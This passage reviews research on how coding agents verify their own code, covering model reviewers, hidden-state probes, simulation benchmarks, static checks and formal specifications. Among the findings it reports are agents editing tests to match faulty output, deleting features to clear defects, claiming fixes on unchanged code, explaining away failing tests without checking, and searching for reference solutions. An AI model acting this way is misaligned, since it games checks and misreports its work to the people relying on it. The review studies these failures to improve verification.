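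Newer models still often edit code that is already correct. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to review and fix five correct code changes, with several runs for each change. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of its runs. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. The instruction to "fix" may have suggested that something was wrong, and an unnecessary edit doesn't necessarily break anything. But when the same models had an external checker that reported no problems, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

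Developers also reject many comments from automatic reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) covers 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit that had received a response. Developers accepted 36.4% of them and rejected 56.3%.

### Signals inside the model

A model's answer might not reflect everything it has computed about the code. As a language model reads a program, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to calculate its next word. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) looked for information about correctness in these hidden states.

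Researchers gave four small open models pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and recorded the hidden states at the end of each prompt. They subtracted one set from the other and found the direction in which the differences varied most. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

The models then had to pick the one correct program out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, selecting by the internal score found the correct program in 50% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model. Asking the models about correctness succeeded in 25% to 41% of tasks, even with the better of two question formats for each model.

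The score may partly reflect style rather than correctness, because the correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution and the three wrong ones came from language models. The four models assigned the reference solution the highest probability of the four programs only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, which suggests that it differed from the code they usually generate. The score was also less accurate when Ribeiro and Devanbu derived the direction from a different benchmark, falling to between 26% and 48% on BigCodeBench.

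In a second test, the score ranks several solutions by the same model, so authorship doesn't differ. On BigCodeBench, choosing the top-ranked solution improved the success rate by an average of 51% over the model's single answer. Choosing a solution at random improved it by 33%, so the ranking itself added much less than 51%.

Wang-Lin and colleagues found a different kind of direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It separates programs that the model confidently calls buggy from those it confidently calls bug-free, whether or not the model is right. Pushing the hidden states away from "buggy" stopped the model from editing at all, so it broke no correct programs but also fixed no wrong ones. Pushing them the other way made the model report more problems, including problems in code that did not exist. The direction therefore changes how readily the model objects without improving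 its judgement.

### When review by a model worked

Review can work much better, even when a model judges its own output. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex translated programming-contest problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. The same model then judged 527 of these specifications, accepting 310 of the 336 correct ones and 49 of the 191 wrong ones. Its detection rate was 74%, its correct-pass rate was 92% and its J was 0.67, more than four times the best J in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

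The same model wrote and reviewed the specifications, so an independent view cannot explain this result. But the reviewer also had the original problem statement and a few of the contest's own test cases, so some of the right answers came from outside the model. The specifications had passed no check other than compiling, so they probably still contained many errors that were easy to see.

More outside evidence improves reviews further. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed patches written by stronger coding agents. When given the official test results, five of the six got better at both accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones, and two of them classified all 122 cases correctly. The same tests determine which patches count as correct, so the experiment mostly measures how well a reviewer can use a decisive result that it would not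 have in practice.

Guo and colleagues therefore also built a version without the official tests. It first checks whether the patch introduced static errors and generates tests, keeping only those that fail on the unpatched code. The reviewer then decides the cases that these checks leave unresolved, which account for most of the false rejections.

Stronger models are not reliably better reviewers. Among the reviewers Guo and colleagues tested, larger models did not consistently do better. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Opus 5.5 was the best both at reviewing and at completing chains of requests, but GPT-6 Astra, which came third at completing the chains, performed close to chance as a reviewer.

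Another approach hides the code from the judge. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) have a model generate varied inputs from the specification and then run the program on them. The model sees only each input and its output, and judges whether the pair fits the specification. In the order example, it would have to compare a price of 100 for an order of exactly 100 with the rule about 10% off "from 100 upwards". It could not copy the mistake from `total > 100`, because it never sees the code. They report that this method labels more programs correctly than competing ones and gives more stable results from run to run. The model would still accept the wrong price if it read "from" as "above".

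## What went wrong in failed runs whose own tests passed

To explain why an agent's checks missed errors, someone has to go through the failed runs and see which tests the agent wrote, how it interpreted the results, and what it changed before submitting its work. Hamdi and colleagues did this for 249 wrong programs from engineering simulation, where code often runs normally but gives the wrong answer.

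### How a simulation can run and still be wrong

Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a steel bracket bends under a load. The laws of mechanics give equations that hold at every point of the bracket, but for most shapes nobody can solve them exactly. The finite element method uses a computer to find an approximate solution. The program divides the bracket into many small blocks (elements) that meet at corner points (nodes). Inside each element, it approximates the displacement with a simple formula that depends only on how far that element's nodes have moved. From this formula and the properties of steel, it calculates how strongly each element resists deformation. It then combines all the elements into one large system of equations, adds the loads and the points where bolts hold the bracket in place, and solves for the displacement of every node. To simulate vibration, the program repeats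 this in small time steps. If the steel bends permanently, it must also track the permanent deformation at each point.

The solver works on whatever equations it receives, so it doesn't crash if a mistake doubles the stiffness of the steel. The simulated bracket just bends half as far, in the same shape. A bigger mistake can be easier to notice. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from molecular simulation, where the user has asked for time steps of 2 femtoseconds. Steps of 10 femtoseconds crash the simulation immediately, while steps of 3 let it finish with the wrong thermodynamics.

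Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens with MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. They had models write input files for 220 problems and compared the equations in each file with those in an expert's version. Among the files that ran, 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 60% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's described a different problem from the one requested. For newer models, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. In a subset that the researchers solved, 56 of 63 files with the wrong equations gave results more than 1% off, compared with 6 of 48 files that matched the expert's equations. The models wrote each file in one attempt, and the OpenAI models had reasoning switched off, so an agent that can test its work would probably do better.

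### The tasks and the failed runs

In each of Hamdi and colleagues' 17 tasks, the model has to write a Python function for a computation described in detail. The functions calculate, for example, the stress in a metal bar stretched past its elastic limit, the bending of a thin plate, the deformation of a rubber-like material, or the vibration of a three-dimensional structure. Some tasks differ only in how many ready-made helper functions the model receives, so the 17 tasks cover 11 different functions. A submission passes only if its output matches that of a reference program on every input in a fixed set.

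Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent programs. Hamdi and colleagues wrote one, SimpleAgent, for the study. It lets the model run Python code or submit, tells it to write and run tests, and accepts a submission only if the latest run ended with exit code 0. The other, OpenHands, is a general-purpose open-source agent that can also edit files, use a terminal and browse the web. In trial runs, some OpenHands agents searched for the reference programs, so the researchers moved the agent into an isolated container.

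In 1,020 runs, the agents submitted 926 programs, of which 677 were right and 249 (about 27%) were wrong. Nearly all of the other 94 runs used up their token budget before submitting a program. In all 249 runs that produced a wrong program, the agent had checked its work in some way.

To classify the failures, the researchers read more than 20 of the runs, tested draft definitions on model judges, and settled on six categories. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then labelled all 249 runs independently. Each judge had the task, the record of the run, the submitted code, the reference program and the benchmark's results, and could give a run several labels. The three chose identical sets of labels for 104 runs. For the other 145, a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed the same material and chose the labels, with instructions not to follow the majority automatically.

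### Six weaknesses in the agents' checks

| Weakness | Runs | Share of the 249 failures | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests left out important cases | 182 | 73.1% | 0.61 |
| Agent relied on generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Code and test shared an error | 71 | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| Agent changed the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Agent edited the code after the last test | 15 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
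| Assertions were too weak | 11 | 4.4% | 0.55 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the three judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The shares add up to far more than 100% because each run has about two labels on average. The top two labels appear together in 137 runs, and at least one of them appears in 220.

These shares describe only wrong submissions, so they are not error rates. For example, the 71 runs with a shared error are 28.5% of the wrong submissions but about 8% of all submissions.

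**Missing cases.** In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to simulate the vibration of a structure made of eight-cornered blocks. It tested its program only on a cube with sides of length 1, lined up with the axes. The tests passed, but the program failed on the benchmark's mesh of distorted blocks. An aligned cube can hide errors that most other shapes would reveal. Programs of this kind calculate on a standard cube and use a small matrix to convert the result to each block's real shape. For an aligned cube, every entry off the matrix's diagonal is zero, so a program that swaps the rows and columns by mistake still gets the right answer, but it gets a wrong answer for a distorted block.

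**Generic consistency checks.** GLM-5.2 failed on the same distorted mesh after confirming that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the program responded properly when the whole body moved without deforming, and that the conversion was right for a unit cube. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of this study, lists symmetry and equilibrium among the field's standard tests. Every correct program passes these checks, but so do many wrong ones. If the stiffness is twice what it should be, the matrix is still symmetric and a rigid movement still produces no force. Finding that mistake takes a case with a known answer, such as the exact deflection of a simple beam.

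**Weak assertions.** GPT-5.6 Luna's own test compared a displacement with its expected value but allowed an error larger than the displacement itself, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Luna's program failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

**Shared errors.** Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in a task about metal that hardens as it stretches. It used the same reading to calculate the expected results for its tests, so the tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. The mistake resembles reading "from 100" as "above 100" in the order example.

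A more rigorous check does not help if it starts from the same misreading. In a second experiment by Song and colleagues, each model wrote down the equations it thought the request called for and then wrote the input file. A program compared the two and reported every difference. The comparison was reliable. When the researchers made 1,313 deliberate changes to the experts' files, the program flagged 1,286 and accepted none of the others. Yet for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, repairs based on this report produced worse files than asking the model to check its own work. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse, the model had introduced new errors by changing the file to match its own equations. Once the researchers corrected the equations, the report helped all three models more than the self-check did.

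**Changed tests.** In a related hardening task, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct stress, but its program computed a different value. Kimi K3 then replaced the correct value in the test with a calculation that matched the program, and the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks. Editing a test is sometimes right, because models sometimes write wrong expected values for correct code.

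An agent can also leave a failing test alone and explain the failure away. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent blamed the failure on an unrelated or pre-existing problem. It had confirmed this in only 23 of those 321 stages by running the same test on the starting code. Some of these explanations were probably right, because 45% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 53% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test.

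**Late edits.** After its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated permanent deformation and submitted the new version untested. That version returned negative totals for a quantity that can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 late edits happened in SimpleAgent, which checks the exit code of the last run but not whether the code has changed since. A tool could prevent this by rerunning the tests on the exact file the agent submits.

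### How far the labels explain the failures

The judges knew which inputs each program had failed on, and any set of tests looks incomplete to someone who knows what it missed. Hamdi and colleagues also didn't label the 677 correct submissions. Many of the agents that wrote those may also have tested only a unit cube, but made no mistake that a cube would hide. So we can't tell from the 73.1% how much narrow tests raise the risk of failure.

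The judges in *FeatureArc* also labelled successful work. When an agent's checks exercised every requirement of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. In 239 failed stages, the checks had covered every requirement and passed, and the previous stage, if there was one, had succeeded. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation caused 24%. One of the researchers reviewed 60 of the 239 and found that in every case the first expectation the code failed followed from the specifications or the existing code, so the agents had the information they needed.

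*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in command-line tasks. It assigns each failed run one type of failure. In 42.2% of the failures, the agent left part of the instructions undone, typically after its own tests had passed. In another 29.5%, it relied on a few hand-picked checks of ordinary inputs. In only 12.9% did the agent stop without checking anything.

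### Good coders and good testers

In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write the functions and, separately, write tests for them, each in a single response and without running any code. A test counted as successful if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version that the researchers had prepared for it. These are eight of the models:

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
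|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the rankings are comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first at writing programs and eighth at writing tests. The top model also differed by task in the earlier benchmark by Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, where Gemini 3 Pro was best at writing programs and GPT-5 was best at writing tests.

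With so few functions, a different selection of tasks could change the ranking. All of Fable's tests succeeded on six tasks and none succeeded on five. Three of those five are versions of the same plate problem.

GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third as a tester, yet the judges found missing cases in 59 of its 68 failed runs as an agent. This may be because the prompt in the test-writing experiment describes what each test should check, whereas an agent working alone has to work that out itself. If so, Luna writes good tests when told what to check but is poor at deciding what to check.

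### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two models. The coder writes the function and can run it up to three times before passing a version to the tester. The tester can read the task description and run a compiled version of the function, but it cannot see the source code or the coder's conversation. It writes tests, keeps them for later versions, and sends back written comments with the names of the failing tests. Only the tester can approve a submission, and only when all its current tests pass. Since it never sees the source, it cannot copy expected values from faulty code, which was the problem in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment.

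The main measure is the chance that three attempts at the same task are all correct. With five attempts per task, there are ten possible groups of three. If four of the five attempts are correct, all three are correct in four of the ten groups, which gives 40%. The measure therefore punishes occasional failures heavily. Averaged over the 17 tasks, the results were:

| Set-up | Three attempts all correct |
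|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, single response | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, single response | 79.4% |
| Fable writes the code, Astra tests it | 84.7% |
| Astra writes the code, Fable tests it | 88.8% |

The better pairing had the higher-ranked tester write the code and the higher-ranked coder test it. This may well be chance, because the two pairings differ by only 4 correct programs out of 85 (79 against 75).

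One run on the rubber-like material shows how the tester can help. Fable's first version reproduced a known solution for uniform stretching with an error of about 0.00000000001. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same distance. The middle point should have moved by that distance too, but it did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's own. The test that exposed the wrong derivative was a generic consistency check, so such checks are worth running even though they cannot establish that a program is correct.

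The pairs still produced silent errors. Fable approved 6 of Astra's wrong programs, and Astra approved 10 of Fable's. All six of those Astra programs came from two tasks that require the coder to work out the formula for the Specht triangle, an element used for thin plates. When the benchmark supplied that formula, Astra solved the plate problem in all five attempts. Yet in the test-writing experiment, both models' tests had rejected every faulty version of the formula that the researchers had prepared. A tester that catches prepared faults can therefore still miss the mistakes another model makes.

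Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and comparing the pairs with the models alone is not a fair test of having a separate tester. The single models wrote one response and could not run code, while the pairs could run code and revise it up to 50 times. Running code can make a large difference even without a second model. When the other six models moved from single responses to SimpleAgent, the same measure changed by between −2 and +39 percentage points. Nobody ran Fable or Astra alone in SimpleAgent, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the tester.

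The pairs also had more computing available. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did as well as or better than groups of agents on multi-step reasoning questions when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. That may not hold for programming, where a tester can learn something new by running the code. Hamdi and colleagues recommend a comparison with equal computing. New tasks would also be better, since Hamdi and colleagues designed the pair after studying failures on these 17.

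### Self-tests that only confirm an assumption

A check can also be too strict, and an agent can miss this when its tests rest on the same assumption as the check. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution to a task is acceptable. A verifier has to accept every valid solution, including ones the agent did not think of. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden solutions, some valid and some not. While writing a verifier, the agent can test it only on solutions it makes up.

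Across 19 models, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with a Youden's J of 0.62, far above the 0.15 of the best reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. However, most of the invalid solutions here contained faults that the researchers had constructed, rather than agents' own undetected mistakes. In the nine models that Yin and colleagues examined more closely, verifiers that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions.

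One task concerned a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any repair that changed a file named `__init__.py`, probably to protect the test set-up, but Django also keeps ordinary code in files with that name. Astra tested the verifier on a correct repair it had written, which edited a different file, `query.py`. After Astra fixed the technical problems that made the first trials fail, the verifier accepted the correct repair and rejected the wrong ones. However, it rejected all four valid solutions in the hidden set because each edited an `__init__.py` file.

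Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The tests showed that the verifier accepted the solution Astra had in mind, but they did not check whether the rule about file names followed from the task. Testing additional correct repairs to `query.py` would not have revealed the problem, just as testing additional aligned cubes would not have revealed a mistake that appears only with distorted blocks. Testing wrong repairs would not have helped either, because the verifier was supposed to reject them, and those tests would have passed whatever the reason for the rejection.

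When the same model worked on this task in Claude Code, its verifier accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones. The model's trial repairs had also edited only `query.py`, so it had tested no more widely than in the failed run. It got the right result because it had not added the unnecessary rule.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers to rules that the task did not justify. In eight, the agent had tried only solutions that the rule allowed. In the other eight, it had never got a correct solution to pass and said so in its final message, so these were not silent errors. The researchers chose the 16 to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split does not indicate how common each problem is.

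Yin and colleagues suggest tests that change something the task leaves open. For the Django verifier, such a test would make a correct repair in another file. In another task, a tool had an optional setting with a stated default, but the verifier treated a missing setting as empty text. Every successful trial had included the setting, and one trial without it would have exposed the mistake. The researchers did not test whether agents write better verifiers when told to use such tests.

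## Syntax and structural errors that compilers, linters and proof checkers let through

An agent's own tests can repeat the agent's mistakes. A static check, which examines code without running it, partly avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules that the agent did not write. But each kind of static check covers only certain properties, and errors outside them pass however often the agent repeats the check.

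### What each check guarantees

| Check | A pass means that | Example of an error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | the file follows the grammar of one language | a call to a function that does not exist |
| Compiler or type checker | the names it can resolve exist and the declared types fit together | `>` in place of `>=` |
| Linter | no rule on its list matched | a breach of a rule that is not on the list |
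| Proof checker | the program meets a stated specification for every allowed input | a specification that leaves out part of the request |

How much a compiler can check depends on the language. Partly for this reason, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos left interpreted languages such as Python out of *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), their study of model-written code. In the case study *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), wrong assumptions about interfaces tended to pass the first static checks in Python and appear only in tests or at run time, while TypeScript's compiler reported them immediately.

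A program can get a clean linter report and still fail most of its correctness tests. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models from 2025 write a program that builds a family tree of species from DNA sequences, three times each. Seven of the nine programs did not run, so the researchers first fixed the errors that were obvious from the error messages. SonarQube, a scanner with 391 rules for Python, then gave all nine its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability, but they passed between zero and five of seven correctness tests. Every program failed the same two tests, perhaps because the prompts were unclear, but there were many other failures that SonarQube had no rule for.

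Projects also have their own rules, such as which parts of the code may import which. *Fixed or Deleted?* planted 31 defects, most of them breaches of such rules, in 25 code changes. Nine free linters, compilers and scanners with default settings found 8 of the 31. A commercial checker found all 31, but the author's company sells it.

An agent can also pass a static check by removing the code that triggers it. When Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed the changes without the commercial checker, it cleared the defects in 44 of 125 runs partly by deleting some of the change, typically a newly added file. It never did this when it had the checker's findings, because the checker also reported deleted files. When the reporting of deleted files was switched off, it did so in 17 of 125 runs.

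### Where malformed code survives

A parser reads one language, but many files contain several. This fragment comes from the kind of configuration file that tells a server how to build a project:

```yaml
python-version: 3.10
run: |
  if [ -f setup.py ] then
    pip install .
  fi
```

The file is in YAML, a format for settings, and a YAML parser accepts it. But the parser reads the unquoted 3.10 as the number 3.1, so the file specifies Python 3.1, released in 2009. The lines after `run` are a shell script, which the parser treats as plain text. The script lacks a semicolon before `then`, so the shell rejects it when the build runs. An agent that tests only its Python code will miss both problems. Web templates and commands assembled from pieces of text can hide errors in the same way, as the SQL query in the order example did.

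Tests can also miss a syntax error in a file they never import. Python parses a file only when something imports or runs it, so the error goes unnoticed until the program loads that file. Running `python -m compileall` on a folder is an easy way to catch these errors, because it parses every Python file there.

Names that a program looks up while running are harder to check. Suppose an agent writes `logger.eror(...)` in the block that handles a failed disk write. Python looks up `eror` only after a write has failed, and Shi and colleagues found that model-written tests rarely check such blocks. A type checker can catch this mistake if it has type information for the logger, but it generally can't catch a misspelt name read from a settings file.

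### Syntax gates in coding agents

Early coding agents often broke files while editing them. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-agent*, which ran a linter on every edit. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the program discarded it, showed the model the error and the code before and after the edit, and asked it to try again. Without this check, a model that had broken a file often kept editing the same lines.

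GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it, a difference of nine tasks. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs included at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Even with the linter, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues classified. Another 52.0% failed because the solution was wrong or too narrow, which a syntax check cannot detect.

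Current agents can get more detailed feedback from a language server, which analyses a project in the background and reports problems such as undefined names and type errors. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an agent program that automatically passes these reports to the model after relevant edits. The agent program ranks the reports, removes duplicates and limits their number, but it can report only what the language server can analyse. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes using this kind of feedback as a reward when training models.

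According to *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), agents that have a choice rarely query a language server. They usually use grep, a simple text search, instead, possibly because their training data contain far more examples of it. The blog post *What 86,726 LLM Code Errors Reveal About Codex CLI Verification Strategy* (2026) describes an optional script that users of OpenAI's Codex can install to compile the code after every edit.

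### Parts that do not fit together

Each file in a project can be well-formed while the project as a whole is broken. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, divide such structural failures into eight classes and built a tool to detect them. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code for 60 tasks from ten open-source projects, with different amounts of the project's code in the prompt. This gave 336 pieces of code, in which the tool found 67 failures:

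| Class | Example | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and return values | a function that should return a value can end without returning one | 29 |
| Contracts between files | one file supplies `user_name` and another reads `username` | 18 |
| Build and configuration | the code needs a setting that the project never declares | 12 |
| Dependencies | the code imports a package that does not exist or that the project has not listed | 3 |
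| Internal functions | the code calls a project function that does not exist in that form | 3 |
| Names | an import refers to something missing from the project | 2 |
| Control flow | a line after a `return` can never run | 0 |
| Security structure | a new web address lacks the login check that similar ones have | 0 |

Strict type checking found 2 of the 67 failures. The tests and the security scanners found none, so all three missed the other 65 (97%). Failures were most common in tasks that cut across several parts of a project, at about 45 per 100 pieces of code, compared with 13 to 16 for simpler tasks.

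The 97% is a share of the failures that Mothukuri and Parizi's own tool reported, and they designed much of that tool to cover gaps in existing tools. It therefore does not mean that compilers miss nearly all structural errors. Mothukuri and Parizi checked only 20 of the 67 findings individually by hand. For the two largest classes, they relied on repeatedly adjusting the detection rules to remove false alarms.

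They then ran the tool on 43 public repositories of AI-written code and got 1,152 findings in 35 of them. One of these repositories was a web application that passed strict type checking and a security scan. Its code read four settings that no file in the repository declared, including an address and a key for its database. TypeScript's compiler accepts any name for such a setting, whether or not it exists, and a missing setting has the value `undefined`.

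Some of these findings may be harmless. Developers often keep keys and addresses out of a public repository and enter them directly on the server, where the tool cannot detect them. The largest group, 474 findings, concerned dependencies. The tool assumes that a Python package has the same name as its import, but the import `yaml`, for example, comes from the package PyYAML.

### Patches that change nothing

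*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder on 212 small changes from the histories of eight open-source C projects. Each model received the affected file and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt at the code. The typical bug fix was four lines long.

The models often used names that did not exist. Static analysis found 31 undeclared identifiers in GPT-4o's code, 50 in Ministral3's and 20 in Qwen3-Coder's. For a function that returns the size of an object, both GPT-4o and Ministral3 called `hashtable_size`, which appears nowhere in the project. The models had no way to compile their code, and an agent that could do so would probably correct most of these errors.

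Compiling would not reveal a patch that changes nothing, because the unchanged code still compiles and passes every test it passed before. In the manual review, GPT-4o had left the code unchanged in 15 cases, Ministral3 in 26 and Qwen3-Coder in 47. In one case, GPT-4o had to fix three functions in a data-structure library. It returned all three unchanged, with a statement that it had fixed the bug. Comparing the files before and after would expose an empty patch but not a small edit that misses the bug.

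Chong and colleagues also ran the projects' test suites. For the video software FFmpeg, they could test 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all passed. Two doctoral students then independently compared the patches with the developers' code and traced inputs that should trigger each bug. They judged 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches correct (13.3%), so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong.

Across the seven projects with test suites, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed and the reviewers judged 60 correct, so pass reliability was at most 48%. It was at most 36% for Ministral3 and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. Reliability was low mainly because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so no test fails if the bug is still there.

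### Errors that stop one language and not another

The same mistake can crash a program in one language and produce a wrong answer in another. Nogueira and colleagues collected 86,726 model-written solutions to programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 crashed or raised an error when run. The collection excludes programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer.

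Counts of runtime errors can miss integer overflow because some languages don't report it. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In Java, adding 1 to that value gives −2,147,483,648 and the program continues, while Rust in debug mode stops the program with an error. With the basic prompt, overflow caused 2,508 of the recorded runtime errors in Rust, or 44%, compared with 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++.

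Models probably make many of the same arithmetic mistakes in all four languages, so many of the unreported overflows in C, C++ and Java presumably became wrong answers. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because Rust programs may use different number types. Rust's optimised release builds also leave out the overflow check by default, so an agent that tests only a release build can miss an error that a debug build would report.

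Badly handled input similarly accounted for about a quarter of the runtime errors in Java and a fifth of those in Rust, but only 4% in C++ and 1% in C. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank space and empty lines, so a program that misreads its input often continues with the wrong values.

Nogueira and colleagues also looked at what happened when a model received feedback on its failed program and tried again, up to twice. "Not fixed" means that a compilation error remained or, for a runtime error, that the new program still crashed or did not compile.

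| Original error | Not fixed | Error gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Number overflow | 65.2% | 27.5% | 7.3% |
| Access outside an array | 67.5% | 28.1% | 4.5% |

Models removed most of the compilation errors in the first three rows, but the resulting programs were usually still wrong. Runtime errors were harder to remove, and for every type, feedback turned a crash into a wrong answer at least twice as often as into a correct program. An agent that stops as soon as the error message disappears would therefore submit mostly wrong code on tasks like these.

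The success rates are low partly because a program had to pass every test to count as fixed, and the models could not solve some of the problems anyway. The models are also old or small. The most recent one, GPT-oss:120b, produced 102 compilation errors in C++ with the basic prompt, compared with 347 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2,486 for the worst model.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

Formal verification addresses the problem of untested inputs. A developer or model writes a specification in a mathematical language, for example that every total of 100 or more gets a 10% discount. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input. If the proof checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, a program that passes cannot violate its specification, provided that any assumptions about other code are true.

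The specification can still contain a silent error. If an agent misreads a discount rule and writes the same mistake into both the code and the specification, the verifier will prove that the code always applies the wrong discount.

A specification can also be true but too weak to rule anything out. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which holds for every list because no list has a negative length. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failed specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and found that 60 were too weak but only 4 were trivial, with no real content.

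In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong code passes verification. They collected 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave each program and its problem description to three models, with reasoning modes off, and had them write a formal specification without telling them whether the program was correct. A good specification should make verification fail for a wrong program.

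| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Specification followed the bug | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 27 | 6 |

The last two columns show why the wrong programs passed. The figures are approximate because the researchers assigned causes automatically from test runs, and these labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. For all three models, a formal specification that matched the bug was a more common cause than one that was too weak. Konstantinou and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary tests, where showing models faulty code led them to treat faulty answers as correct.

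Successful verification multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 7 for GPT-5.5 but only about 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, according to the formula for pass reliability. A failed verification was weak evidence of a bug, since about three quarters or more of the correct programs also failed.

An example from Wang and colleagues suggests why a model might copy the code when it writes a specification. The task is to count the cells in a growing diamond shape, and the program uses the correct formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification with the same formula, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the problem description, it defined each shape in terms of the previous one, as the description does, and the verifier could not complete the proof. A specification that restates the code is easy to prove whether the code is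 right or wrong, so an agent that revises its specification until verification succeeds may gradually come to specify whatever the code already does.

The problem also affects work on real software. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, produced formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three verification tools:

| What the model had to work with | Problems solved |
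|---|---|
| No specification or verifier | 85.0% |
| A verifier and its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The model did not clearly benefit from writing its own specification, but it benefited much more from being given a correct one. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, though the specification still added 6.9 points beyond that information alone. The correct specifications were based partly on the developers' fixes and the hidden tests, so they gave the model outside information about what the code should do.

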